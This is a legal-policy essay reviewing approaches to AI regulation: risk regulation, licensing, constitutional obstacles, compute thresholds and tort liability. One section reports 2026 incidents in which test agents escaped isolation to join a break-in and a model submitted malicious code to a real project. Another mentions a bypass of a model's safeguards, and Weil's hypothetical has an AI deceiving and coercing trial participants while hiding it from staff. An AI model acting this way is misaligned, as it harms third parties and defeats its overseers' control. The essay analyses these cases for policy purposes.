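In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, raises a problem that has little to do with extinction. Kaminski examined the draft EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, two American bills and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency. All of them treat the harms of AI as risks, meaning harms that regulators estimate across a whole population and try to reduce in advance. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski's short version of the argument, explains that this approach is attractive because the harms of AI often occur at scale, are hard to trace to a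 cause and may not have happened yet, which makes them difficult to deal with in a lawsuit.

Choosing risk regulation has consequences, which Kaminski calls "policy baggage". Regulators who take this approach usually assume that people will use the technology. They ask how to repair a system for scoring defendants, for example, and seldom ask whether courts should score defendants at all.

It also favours harms that someone can count. In its mathematical form, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable loss. A regulator can set an acceptable level for a toxic chemical far more easily than it can tell a developer to make a system fair. The draft EU act called for tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and Kaminski asks how anyone could set these for an injury to dignity or autonomy.

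A political choice can also look scientific when it is expressed as a number. When American regulators decided how much of a cancer-causing substance to allow in food, they divided the safe dose for animals by one hundred to get a figure for humans. The factor reflected their judgment about how cautious to be. Kaminski fears that technical bodies writing AI standards will decide what counts as fair in the same way, where voters are unlikely to notice.

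The last difficulty is that risk regulation often neither compensates injured people, as damages do, nor shows regulators where their rules have failed, as a series of lawsuits does. It can even take away a right to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices displaced injured patients' claims under state law. Of the laws and proposals Kaminski examined, only the EU's data protection law and a bill in Washington State gave individuals some right to contest a decision made by AI.

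Laws on catastrophic risk share many of these problems. California defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and money lost, all of which an official can count. The definition doesn't cover people whom a hiring program wrongly rejects, however many there are. A statute about disasters can reasonably leave them out, but the omission would become a problem if legislators thought that such a statute had dealt with AI as a whole.

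The best reply is in Kaminski's own article, which grants that risk regulation is arguably well suited to precautions against catastrophe. Rules set in advance matter more for catastrophes than for a dispute about one job, because a company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay the damages. Some of the baggage also belongs only to the lighter kinds of risk regulation, since agencies that license drugs or nuclear reactors can and do refuse approval altogether.

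A preference for harms that can be measured can also disadvantage people worried about catastrophe. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, and Kolt criticizes conventional risk analysis for encouraging officials to ignore dangers they can't quantify. Kaminski similarly notes that complex systems tend to produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones that nobody can predict. Scholars of discrimination and extinction could therefore both object to a regulator that acts only on what it can measure. Kaminski would keep risk regulation, use more of its tools, and consider adding individual rights and liability, none of which requires lawmakers to choose between addressing bias and addressing catastrophe.

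### Law made before the harm

A more general objection is that lawmakers should rarely or never try to anticipate harm. Thierer (2023) makes this objection in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He defends "permissionless innovation", which lets people develop a technology without prior approval. The opposite policy, the precautionary principle, causes losses that are easy to overlook because they are medicines, products and jobs that never come into existence. Some of the missing inventions might have protected people from other disasters, so Thierer argues that too much caution can itself create an existential risk.

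Like McGinnis, Thierer expects that no major power will hold back while its rivals may be advancing, so he considers a global pause futile. Inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, but AI needs only data and computing power, which have many innocent uses. He cites a claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. This is true of small models, but training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which inspectors could find.

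Thierer finds a precedent for today's fears in the early Cold War. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end, perhaps before the century was over, unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. Humanity survived without a world government, but this is weak evidence that the danger was small, since only people who survive a danger can look back on it. Governments also did a good deal to reduce the risk, including signing the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Thierer discusses that treaty and admits that nobody can tell how much of the success was due to such agreements and how much to the expense of building a bomb.

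Dickinson makes the more developed legal argument. It begins with a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, and then legislate. The Catholic Church first praised the printing press as a "divine art", but after the Reformation it required papal approval for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. According to Dickinson, such laws go wrong for several reasons:

- Legislators lack the knowledge they need. Dickinson relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the most useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central authority can collect it.
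- Established companies influence the rules and use them against new competitors.
- Agencies find it so slow and legally risky to revise a rule that it stays in force after the technology has changed.

Dickinson would rather let courts apply general law to each new case. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle, and nobody can find the fault in its software. A court could leave the injured driver uncompensated or hold the maker strictly liable. It could presume that the maker was careless unless the maker proves otherwise, as courts sometimes do when a surgeon leaves a pad inside a patient. It could also ask whether the car causes less harm on average than other drivers, human and automated. Dickinson does not choose among these answers, because the argument requires only that existing law has several.

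The car crash example works because the crash leaves behind a court, a claimant and a manufacturer that can pay damages. Dickinson's rule that legal restrictions should follow innovation assumes that society can absorb the first injury and learn from it. Society could not do that with a disaster that kills a million people. The main historical examples are the printing press, popular entertainment such as novels and comic books, and the elevator. People did exaggerate those dangers, but none of them could have killed a large part of the population, so they provide little evidence about a technology that might.

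Thierer thinks precaution is most justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He accepts that some precautionary rules may be necessary for lethal autonomous weapons. So he and the scholars of catastrophic risk disagree mainly about whether advanced AI also warrants precaution, and how certain anyone must be before deciding that it does.

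Gould and Van Loo (2025) accept much of the criticism of legislatures but draw the opposite conclusion. After studying how Congress dealt with financial crises, the two law professors propose ways to write laws that are less likely to fail. Automatic triggers would update a law when conditions change. Agencies would have explicit power to deal with threats Congress did not foresee, and could raise the minimum standards in the statute but not lower them. Federal, state and private enforcers would share the work, so one captured or idle agency could not defeat the law.

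These devices deal better with obsolete and captured rules than with ignorance. Someone still has to choose what triggers a rule, and a bad choice would automatically bring the wrong rule into effect. The major questions doctrine could also limit a broad grant of power. A Lawfare commentary recommends almost the reverse, that legislators limit how long a technology law lasts and consider doing nothing. An expiry date makes sense if the more likely mistake is a needless rule that nobody repeals, but a minimum that agencies cannot lower makes more sense if a disaster would be irreversible.

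### After the security incidents of 2026

In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. Nobody died in either incident, and people still disagree about whether a break-in could lead to mass death.

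Agents that break into another company's computers are now a present harm with identifiable victims. This weakens, above all, the premise that loss of control is too remote to deserve attention. Calo had doubted that AI could escape containment, and the Brookings commentary maintained that AI models do nothing unless people tell them to. But attention is still scarce, as Calo described. Legislators who spend a month on runaway agents do not spend it on hiring software, and the danger from agents does not reduce the harm to applicants whom that software rejects.

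A break-in embarrasses the company that made the agent and exposes it to lawsuits, but it also shows the public how capable the agents are. Whether new rules would benefit the largest companies depends on what the rules require, which can't be determined from the incidents.

Thierer's and Dickinson's position changes more. A rule against letting test agents reach the open internet would now respond to a tangible harm, so legislators could adopt it without guessing. Dickinson could still answer that the law already prohibits breaking into computers, but such laws generally depend on a person's intent, and no person appears to have ordered this attack. Legislators learned nothing from the incidents about dangers that have not yet appeared, such as an AI-made pandemic, so the case against regulating those dangers is unchanged.

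The break-ins don't weaken Kaminski's criticism, and they may make it more relevant. Because break-ins are easy to count, lawmakers who respond to them may write more rules based on measurable damage and give little thought to compensation. The incidents also support one of Kaminski's practical complaints from 2023, that AI laws made too little use of kill switches, emergency training and fixed points at which an operator must shut a system down.

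## From 2023: administrative law and control before release

The basic case for ex ante regulation is that no company can pay damages for a million deaths, so the government has to control dangerous systems before anyone releases them.

American governments have more often regulated only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recall that the Federal Aviation Administration was created in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress reformed financial regulation only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent in the Great Recession. The country was able to recover from both, but Mark and Scher doubt that people could recover in the same way after losing control of a system more intelligent than they are. They are not neutral, since Scher has also co-written a paper on how to halt dangerous AI development. Their examples are good evidence that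 legislators act late, but not that an AI disaster would be irreversible.

### From drug approval to frontier licences

The most popular comparison is with the FDA, which Andrew Tutt used in the title of his 2017 article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. "Algorithms" covers nearly all software, but by 2023 the proposals concerned a handful of models. One of the first was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Cullen O'Keefe and others. Early proposals identified these models by the computing power used to train them. The usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which then meant about $100 million in training costs, according to O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Arbel, Tokson and Lin also called for licences in this period. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) describes a fuller scheme, in which the government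 would track and license the chips, the training of frontier models and their release.

Mark and Scher borrow from three agencies to explain how such licences might work:

- The FAA approves an aircraft's design, and separately approves the manufacture of copies.
- The FDA deals with a drug's maker from the early laboratory tests until after the drug is on sale, so it has several chances to notice a danger.
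- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a second licence to run it, and insists on features that prevent accidents. An AI developer might similarly have to keep a model disconnected from the internet.

An AI regulator could apply such controls to training, to access through the company's servers, and to the release of a model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

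These comparisons are weakest on evidence. The FDA can ask for a clinical trial because scientists know how to run one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) described the science of rigorous safety tests for AI models as "still in its infancy". A regulator without reliable tests would have to refuse every model or approve some on weak evidence.

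### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court first named the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The doctrine requires agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress to act on matters of great importance.

Bullock and colleagues imagine how the doctrine could defeat an AI regulator. Congress passes a licensing law and tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, to define frontier models by "technical conditions" and keep the definition up to date. BIS chooses a computing-power threshold. Ten years later, developers learn to build equally capable systems with far less computing power, so BIS adds a test of what a model can do. A sceptical court could decide that Congress had never clearly authorised licensing on such a subjective basis, leaving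 the new systems outside the licensing requirement.

Congress could avoid this by mentioning capability tests in the statute, but it cannot list every future development. If it instead gives the agency very broad power, it may violate the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its power to legislate. The doctrine is currently lenient, requiring only that a statute contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. By 2024 the Supreme Court had struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. But Justice Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions itself. If a majority adopted that view, a law that left the agency to decide which models are dangerous could be struck down.

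Even an agency with clear authority can take from several months to several years to make a rule, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule on chip exports to China took effect. Congress can also shorten the process by statute. Mark and Scher nevertheless consider these constraints on rulemaking the largest obstacle to licensing.

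### *Loper Bright* and the end of deference

For decades, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with a dispute about motors. A federal energy law covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The court upheld the department's reading because it found the statute ambiguous and the reading reasonable. Today the court would probably choose the interpretation it found more faithful to the statute, and the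 manufacturers would have a better chance.

"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small". A statute might cover any model that performs as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but name no agency to work out how much computing power that takes in later years. If an agency published a figure for 2030, a developer just above it could sue, and a judge would decide whether the figure stood. Justice Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding what rules constrain AI. Bullock and colleagues think this somewhat exaggerated, because Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. The ruling does more harm to agencies that rely on implied powers, and some may regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits.

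### Code, weights and outputs as speech

American courts are hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. If a regulator refused to let a developer release a model, the developer could argue that the model is speech and the refusal is censorship.

The best-known precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as an academic project. He wanted to publish it, but export rules required a licence. In 1996 a federal district court treated the program as speech and the licence requirement as a prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, an appeals court later distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The case did not produce a binding precedent, and courts have since asked how functional a given piece of software is.

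Mark and Scher conclude that on this approach the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody can read. LawAI's survey also finds a stronger argument for restricting weights than for restricting other code. If they are right, constitutional protection is weakest for weights, which regulators most need to control because nobody can recall them once they are public.

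The First Amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model, much as it protects what they write with other tools, though the model itself has no speech rights. A rule requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than a ban on output about listed subjects.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing law with adequate procedural safeguards for developers to survive even if a court finds that it restrains speech. They are less confident about classifying AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. To stop a scientist from publishing, the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and a forecast about future AI systems may not satisfy a judge. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the paper as a starting point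 on a subject outside its governance team's expertise.

### Compensation after a shutdown

A developer might also demand compensation for a shutdown under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrets count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, and that AI companies depend on them heavily because copyright probably doesn't cover model weights.

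A court first asks whether the government has eliminated all economically beneficial use of the property. If so, there has been a taking. If some value remains, the court applies the *Penn Central* test, which considers how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

Musser writes about laws that make companies disclose information. Disclosure can destroy a trade secret completely, whereas a shutdown leaves the secret intact. A company that had to withdraw a model for a month could still study it, repair it and sell it later, so its claim would probably depend on the *Penn Central* test. An order to delete the weights permanently would come much closer to total loss. The nearest comparison may be a ban on an app. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum on the law that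 threatened to ban TikTok, applies *Penn Central* and argues that the government owes nothing for banning foreign web services. It also notes that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on the test.

Musser adds that the government may not have to pay for property it takes in an emergency. This would help the government more if a model were attacking hospitals than if officials had acted on a poorly supported report. A takings claim is usually a demand for money, so it need not prevent the shutdown. But a federal appeals court invalidated an entire Massachusetts law on tobacco formulas because the law offered no way to compensate the companies. A licensing statute could reduce the risk of being invalidated by sending claims to arbitration first, as the pesticide law in *Monsanto* did.

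### Powers the government already has

LawAI's survey of July 2024 examines how much of a licensing system the president could build without a new statute. Its short answer is that existing powers could not support the whole system. It then reviews eleven groups of powers, starting with the most promising.

| Existing power | Possible use on frontier AI | LawAI's estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and safety tests | In use; more use reasonably likely |
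| Export controls | License exports of chips, and perhaps of weights | In use for chips; new uses likely |
| Emergency powers | Restrict foreign transactions; perhaps close data centres | Restrictions in use; closures unlikely |
| Conditions on federal funding | Make contractors follow safety rules | Reasonably likely |
| Consumer protection law | Sue over careless releases; study the industry | Licensing unlikely; tracking somewhat likely |
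| Review of foreign investment | Block foreign stakes in AI companies | Unlikely as a direct tool |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restrict models that could reveal nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely |
| Copyright law | Halt training on copyrighted works | Unlikely as a direct tool |
| Antitrust law | Let rivals agree on safety standards or a pause | Unlikely as a direct tool |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Sue to stop the release of a model that helps make weapons | Unlikely |
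| Rules on dangerous pathogens | Restrict models that could help criminals obtain them | Unlikely |

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports from AI developers. That requirement ended after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

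The estimate for export controls proved accurate. Maldonado recounts in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that in 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would let users find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem narrow, but it took both models offline for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

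LawAI's survey had explained that export law can have such effects inside the United States because showing a controlled item to a foreigner in the country can count as an export, and because BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter, without asking for public comments. The government could therefore in effect shut down a model without a licensing law, and it did so without the safeguards such a law would normally contain. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* asks Congress to set a standard of evidence for these orders, modelled on the written findings that sanctions law requires. In August 2026 five senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use against advanced models and what standards it would apply.

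### Defining a "frontier model"

A law that covers only the most capable models needs a way to identify them. Computing power appeals to legislators because it is a number that a developer can estimate before training and a regulator can check afterwards. More computing power has generally produced more capable models, and only rich companies can afford the amounts required. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No model was then known to have used more than half that amount, so the threshold would apply after the next large increase in computing power. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵.

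Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. Better training methods let developers get the same capability from less computing power. Newer "reasoning" models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation relied on an assumption about training that events had already undermined.

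A small model may also be dangerous and a highly capable one harmless. The Biden order set a computing threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* goes further, arguing that a modest system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory. Its examples are mostly routine harms such as bias and unreliable answers, so it is a better argument against using computing thresholds throughout AI law than against using them in a law on catastrophe.

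Legislators have made this mistake before. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its processing speed. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the government repeatedly had to raise the limit. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows how hard the drafting is. An early version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any later model that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which only a new statute could have changed. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on.

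Bullock and colleagues also consider defining the regulated models by capability, risk or unfamiliarity. Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but it is hard to measure, and nobody can measure it until training is over. Risk is even harder to measure. A definition based on unfamiliarity would resemble American chemicals law, which requires special permission for any substance not yet on an official list. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it. This fits the worry about unknown dangers well, but someone would have to decide when a model had become familiar. The most workable arrangement is probably for the statute to define the category broadly and explicitly allow an agency to set and change the technical details. Regulators can then use computing power to choose which models to test, and use the test results to decide which to restrict.

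### "Radical optionality"

By 2026 some of LawAI's own researchers were arguing against licences for the time being. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term and to spend the time preparing for it. Both had worked on the 2024 survey, which called tracking and licensing a promising strategy. Their case depends on four assumptions:

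1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what their risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

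The second assumption counts against an FDA for AI. Winter and Bullock think governments predict technology badly and then find their rules hard to change. Their example is a 1992 law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also answer the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit, replying like Thierer that research would continue abroad and that powerful AI might itself prevent other disasters. The second reply shows that appeals to infinite loss cannot settle the matter, but it gives no reason to think the benefits are more likely than the dangers.

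They would have governments start on the following now:

- Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information confidentially to the federal government. Independent audits would come later.
- Employees could report serious dangers without retaliation, even if their company had broken no law.
- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, a statutory basis and more money.
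- The government would write security standards against the theft of weights, and set up secure ways to share information with companies and allies.
- Agencies would pay more for technical staff and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.
- Rules would have definitions that agencies can update, or would take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Congress would also leave state AI laws alone until it had decided on a federal approach to replace them. Most of these measures would cost companies little. Taxpayers would bear most of the expense, and Winter and Bullock would accept "an almost unlimited amount" of it. They would fund a measure with only a 5 percent chance of being useful, because it concerns the most important invention in history. That reasoning would justify almost any project connected with AI, and it doesn't help a government choose between two of them when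 skilled staff are scarce.

Winter and Bullock expect critics to say that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They worry more that a government might use control of AI to entrench itself, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. But they also write that the classic catastrophes, such as a runaway system or an engineered plague, require quick executive action "above all else". Under their proposal, officials facing a sudden disaster would be well informed but might lack the legal power to act.

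Supporters of licensing can also object that the plan does not say when preparation should end. If officials must wait until a danger is clear, and the first clear sign is the disaster itself, they will act too late. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are at least politically realistic, and that people who want stricter laws should support them anyway. This reply is persuasive unless legislators treat a mild law as a reason not to pass a stronger one.

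The agent incidents of July 2026 strengthened the case for the information-gathering part of the plan. According to LawAI, its head of US policy said at an event in August that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate.

### Rules that wait for automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier offer a more exact answer on when to regulate. O'Keefe favours significant regulation, while Frazier, who designed the model course on AI safety law, now prefers a more hands-off approach. But both expect AI to do much of the work that regulation demands, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and writing reports. They therefore propose an "automatability trigger", under which Congress would pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Supporters of regulation would accept the delay in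 exchange for opponents' commitment to the later rule.

Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. The bill would cover a model if training used more than $10 million of computing power and the model gives dangerous help to a person without advanced training in synthetic biology. Help counts as dangerous if it raises that person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent, or halves the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Human experts currently have to test for this, and large companies can afford the testing more easily than small ones.

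Under the sample clause, the bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that there is an automated tool for identifying covered models. The tool may wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. It must be available to every affected company on fair terms for at most $10,000 per test, and must produce a summary that a person can easily check. All these figures are placeholders that legislators could change.

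If developers submitted 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, a tool with the permitted error rates would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the 990 harmless ones. About half of the flagged models would be harmless, so the summary for human review matters a great deal. The price cap works well because a test would cost at most a thousandth of the $10 million in computing power that brings a model under the bill.

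The limit on missed models is much harder to verify. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, the Secretary would have to see it identify about 300 of them without missing any. There may never be 300 such models, and building them to test the tool would be reckless. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but it would not establish with the same confidence that the tool met the 1 percent limit. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the tool's results to train a model to be better at making pathogens.

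AI may also become dangerous before it can automate compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier concede this, but they expect AI that weak to be less dangerous as well. That is plausible for risks that grow with general ability, but less so for a specialised biology model, which could be dangerous while general-purpose systems were still poor at testing it.

They hope the prospect of a market will encourage companies to build compliance tools. But the leading AI companies may be best placed to build them, and a developer that dislikes the rule has a reason not to build the tool that would bring it into force. Cheap tests also don't reduce other costs, such as sales lost during a compulsory waiting period.

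The clause depends most of all on the Secretary. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in the clause forces the Secretary to make a determination, and that a strongly deregulatory administration could delay the rule well beyond what Congress intended. They say that legislators could add such a duty. With a deadline, the Secretary would have to decide but could still find that no tool is good enough, and a court would hesitate to overrule a judgment that the statute leaves to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". Congress could also fix a date on which the rule starts whatever the Secretary decides, but it would then have to guess at AI's progress, which the trigger was supposed to avoid.

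## From 2024: tort liability as a way to price catastrophe

Under a licensing scheme, officials must decide which precautions are good enough, often before anyone knows much about the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would let AI companies decide and make them pay for whatever risk remains. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages that reflect how much worse an accident could have been. The draft appeared on SSRN in January 2024 and soon drew replies. The Oregon Law Review will publish it in 2027 under a new title, as Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

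Weil used to advocate carbon taxes and, like Kolt, starts from the harm that companies impose on people who are not their customers. A tax works well for carbon because every ton does the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one driver's exhaust. A fair tax on AI would be hard to set because one model may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. But someone harmed by AI can often identify the system responsible and sue the company behind it.

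### From negligence to strict liability

To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be very difficult with frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to build a reliably safe system. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he allows for exceptions. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind both used a standard safeguard and Meta did not, someone injured by Meta's system might well win.

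Products liability is less strict than it sounds. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a product that left the factory in faulty condition, even if the manufacturer was careful, but for AI that would mean something like shipping a model with the wrong weights. A victim would more likely claim that the design was defective, and would then have to describe a reasonable alternative design, which is nearly the same problem as proving negligence. Courts also may not treat an AI model as a product.

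Weil therefore wants judges to treat training and releasing AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous activities, which would make the developer strictly liable. Judges consider how large the danger is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Frontier AI fits some of these criteria fairly well, since only a few companies develop it and, if Weil is right, care alone cannot make it safe, but its usefulness weighs against strict liability. Judges also hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically refuse to apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer after it has sold a dangerous object. That refusal could protect a developer that had published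 its model's weights.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would rather improve the law of negligence, partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits AI brings to people who don't pay for it. Under a "malfunction doctrine" similar to one in products liability, victims could take their case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model had behaved much like a human criminal or had plainly been less safe than people could legitimately expect. This would remove much of the difficulty Weil describes, but the doctrine does not deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for.

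### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone would not solve the problem of companies that could not pay the damages they owed, or of disasters that left nobody to sue. Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies reach about $10 billion at most. At the $10 million that American regulators typically assign to a life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. His draft assumed that companies could insure for as much as $1 trillion, but he would now start with a lower limit and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover.

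In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts use punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it cannot find enough willing participants, it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but could not have been confident that any failure would be so limited. Suppose the jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A legislature could divert part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety.

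The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the release. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests that experts test particular routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate how likely the system is to be capable of it and how likely a capable system would be to take it. The total would be a minimum, since the experts would overlook some routes. Weil doesn't expect juries to be accurate, but he thinks rough estimates are good enough if they are not consistently too high or too low, because a company bases its decisions on the damages it expects to pay on average.

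The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that would increase damages for each item an accident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds that list arbitrary. He would rather estimate the risk itself, even badly, though he could accept a simpler formula in a statute if it were well designed.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The accident's expected cost is $1 million, which ordinary damages cover. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million, but nobody could collect damages for it. To bear that cost too, the developer must pay punitive damages for the smaller accident. Because that accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the punitive damages must be 100 times the catastrophe's expected cost,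 or $10 billion.

Weil's own formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages, S, is:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could collect, here $100 million.
- CP is the harm the plaintiff suffered, here $100 million if all the victims sue together.
- CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate, here $1 million.
- EP measures how far preventing this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries courts could compensate.

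With only one kind of accident, EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. The formula then gives $100 million times 100, the same $10 billion.

Weil is not consistent about CT, however. He defines it as expected harm, but then says that in practice a court need only work out how much harm the system actually did. On that reading, CT is $100 million and the punitive damages are only $100 million. Since the accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay $1 million for a risk of $100 million. The clinical trial example has the same problem, because the $2 billion ignores how likely the smaller accident was. The two readings agree only if some accident of this kind is almost certain to happen. Otherwise, a court must use expected harm to achieve Weil's aim, which means estimating the probability of the small accident as well as that of the catastrophe.

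The last fraction matters when there are several kinds of accident. If a precaution that halves the plaintiff's expected injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. Suppose the system could cause either of two accidents, each with a 1 in 100 chance and $100 million in harm. EP is 1 for the accident in which it deceives its operators and 0.2 for the one in which it makes clumsy accounting errors. CT is now $2 million and EA is 0.6.

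| Accident | EP | Punitive damages if it happens | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving operators | 1 | $8.33 billion | $83.3 million |
| Accounting errors | 0.2 | $1.67 billion | $16.7 million |

The developer still expects to pay $100 million in total, but it now has five times as much reason to prevent deception as to prevent accounting errors.

### If the developer has only $5 billion

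If the developer in the single-accident example is worth only $5 billion, it has $4.9 billion left after compensating the victims, but owes $10 billion in punitive damages. Its expected punitive payment is 1 percent of $4.9 billion, or $49 million, less than half of the $100 million risk it creates. It also gains nothing from moderate improvements in safety. Halving the chance of catastrophe would reduce the punitive damages to $5 billion, which would still bankrupt it. It would have to reduce the risk by more than 51 percent to save any money.

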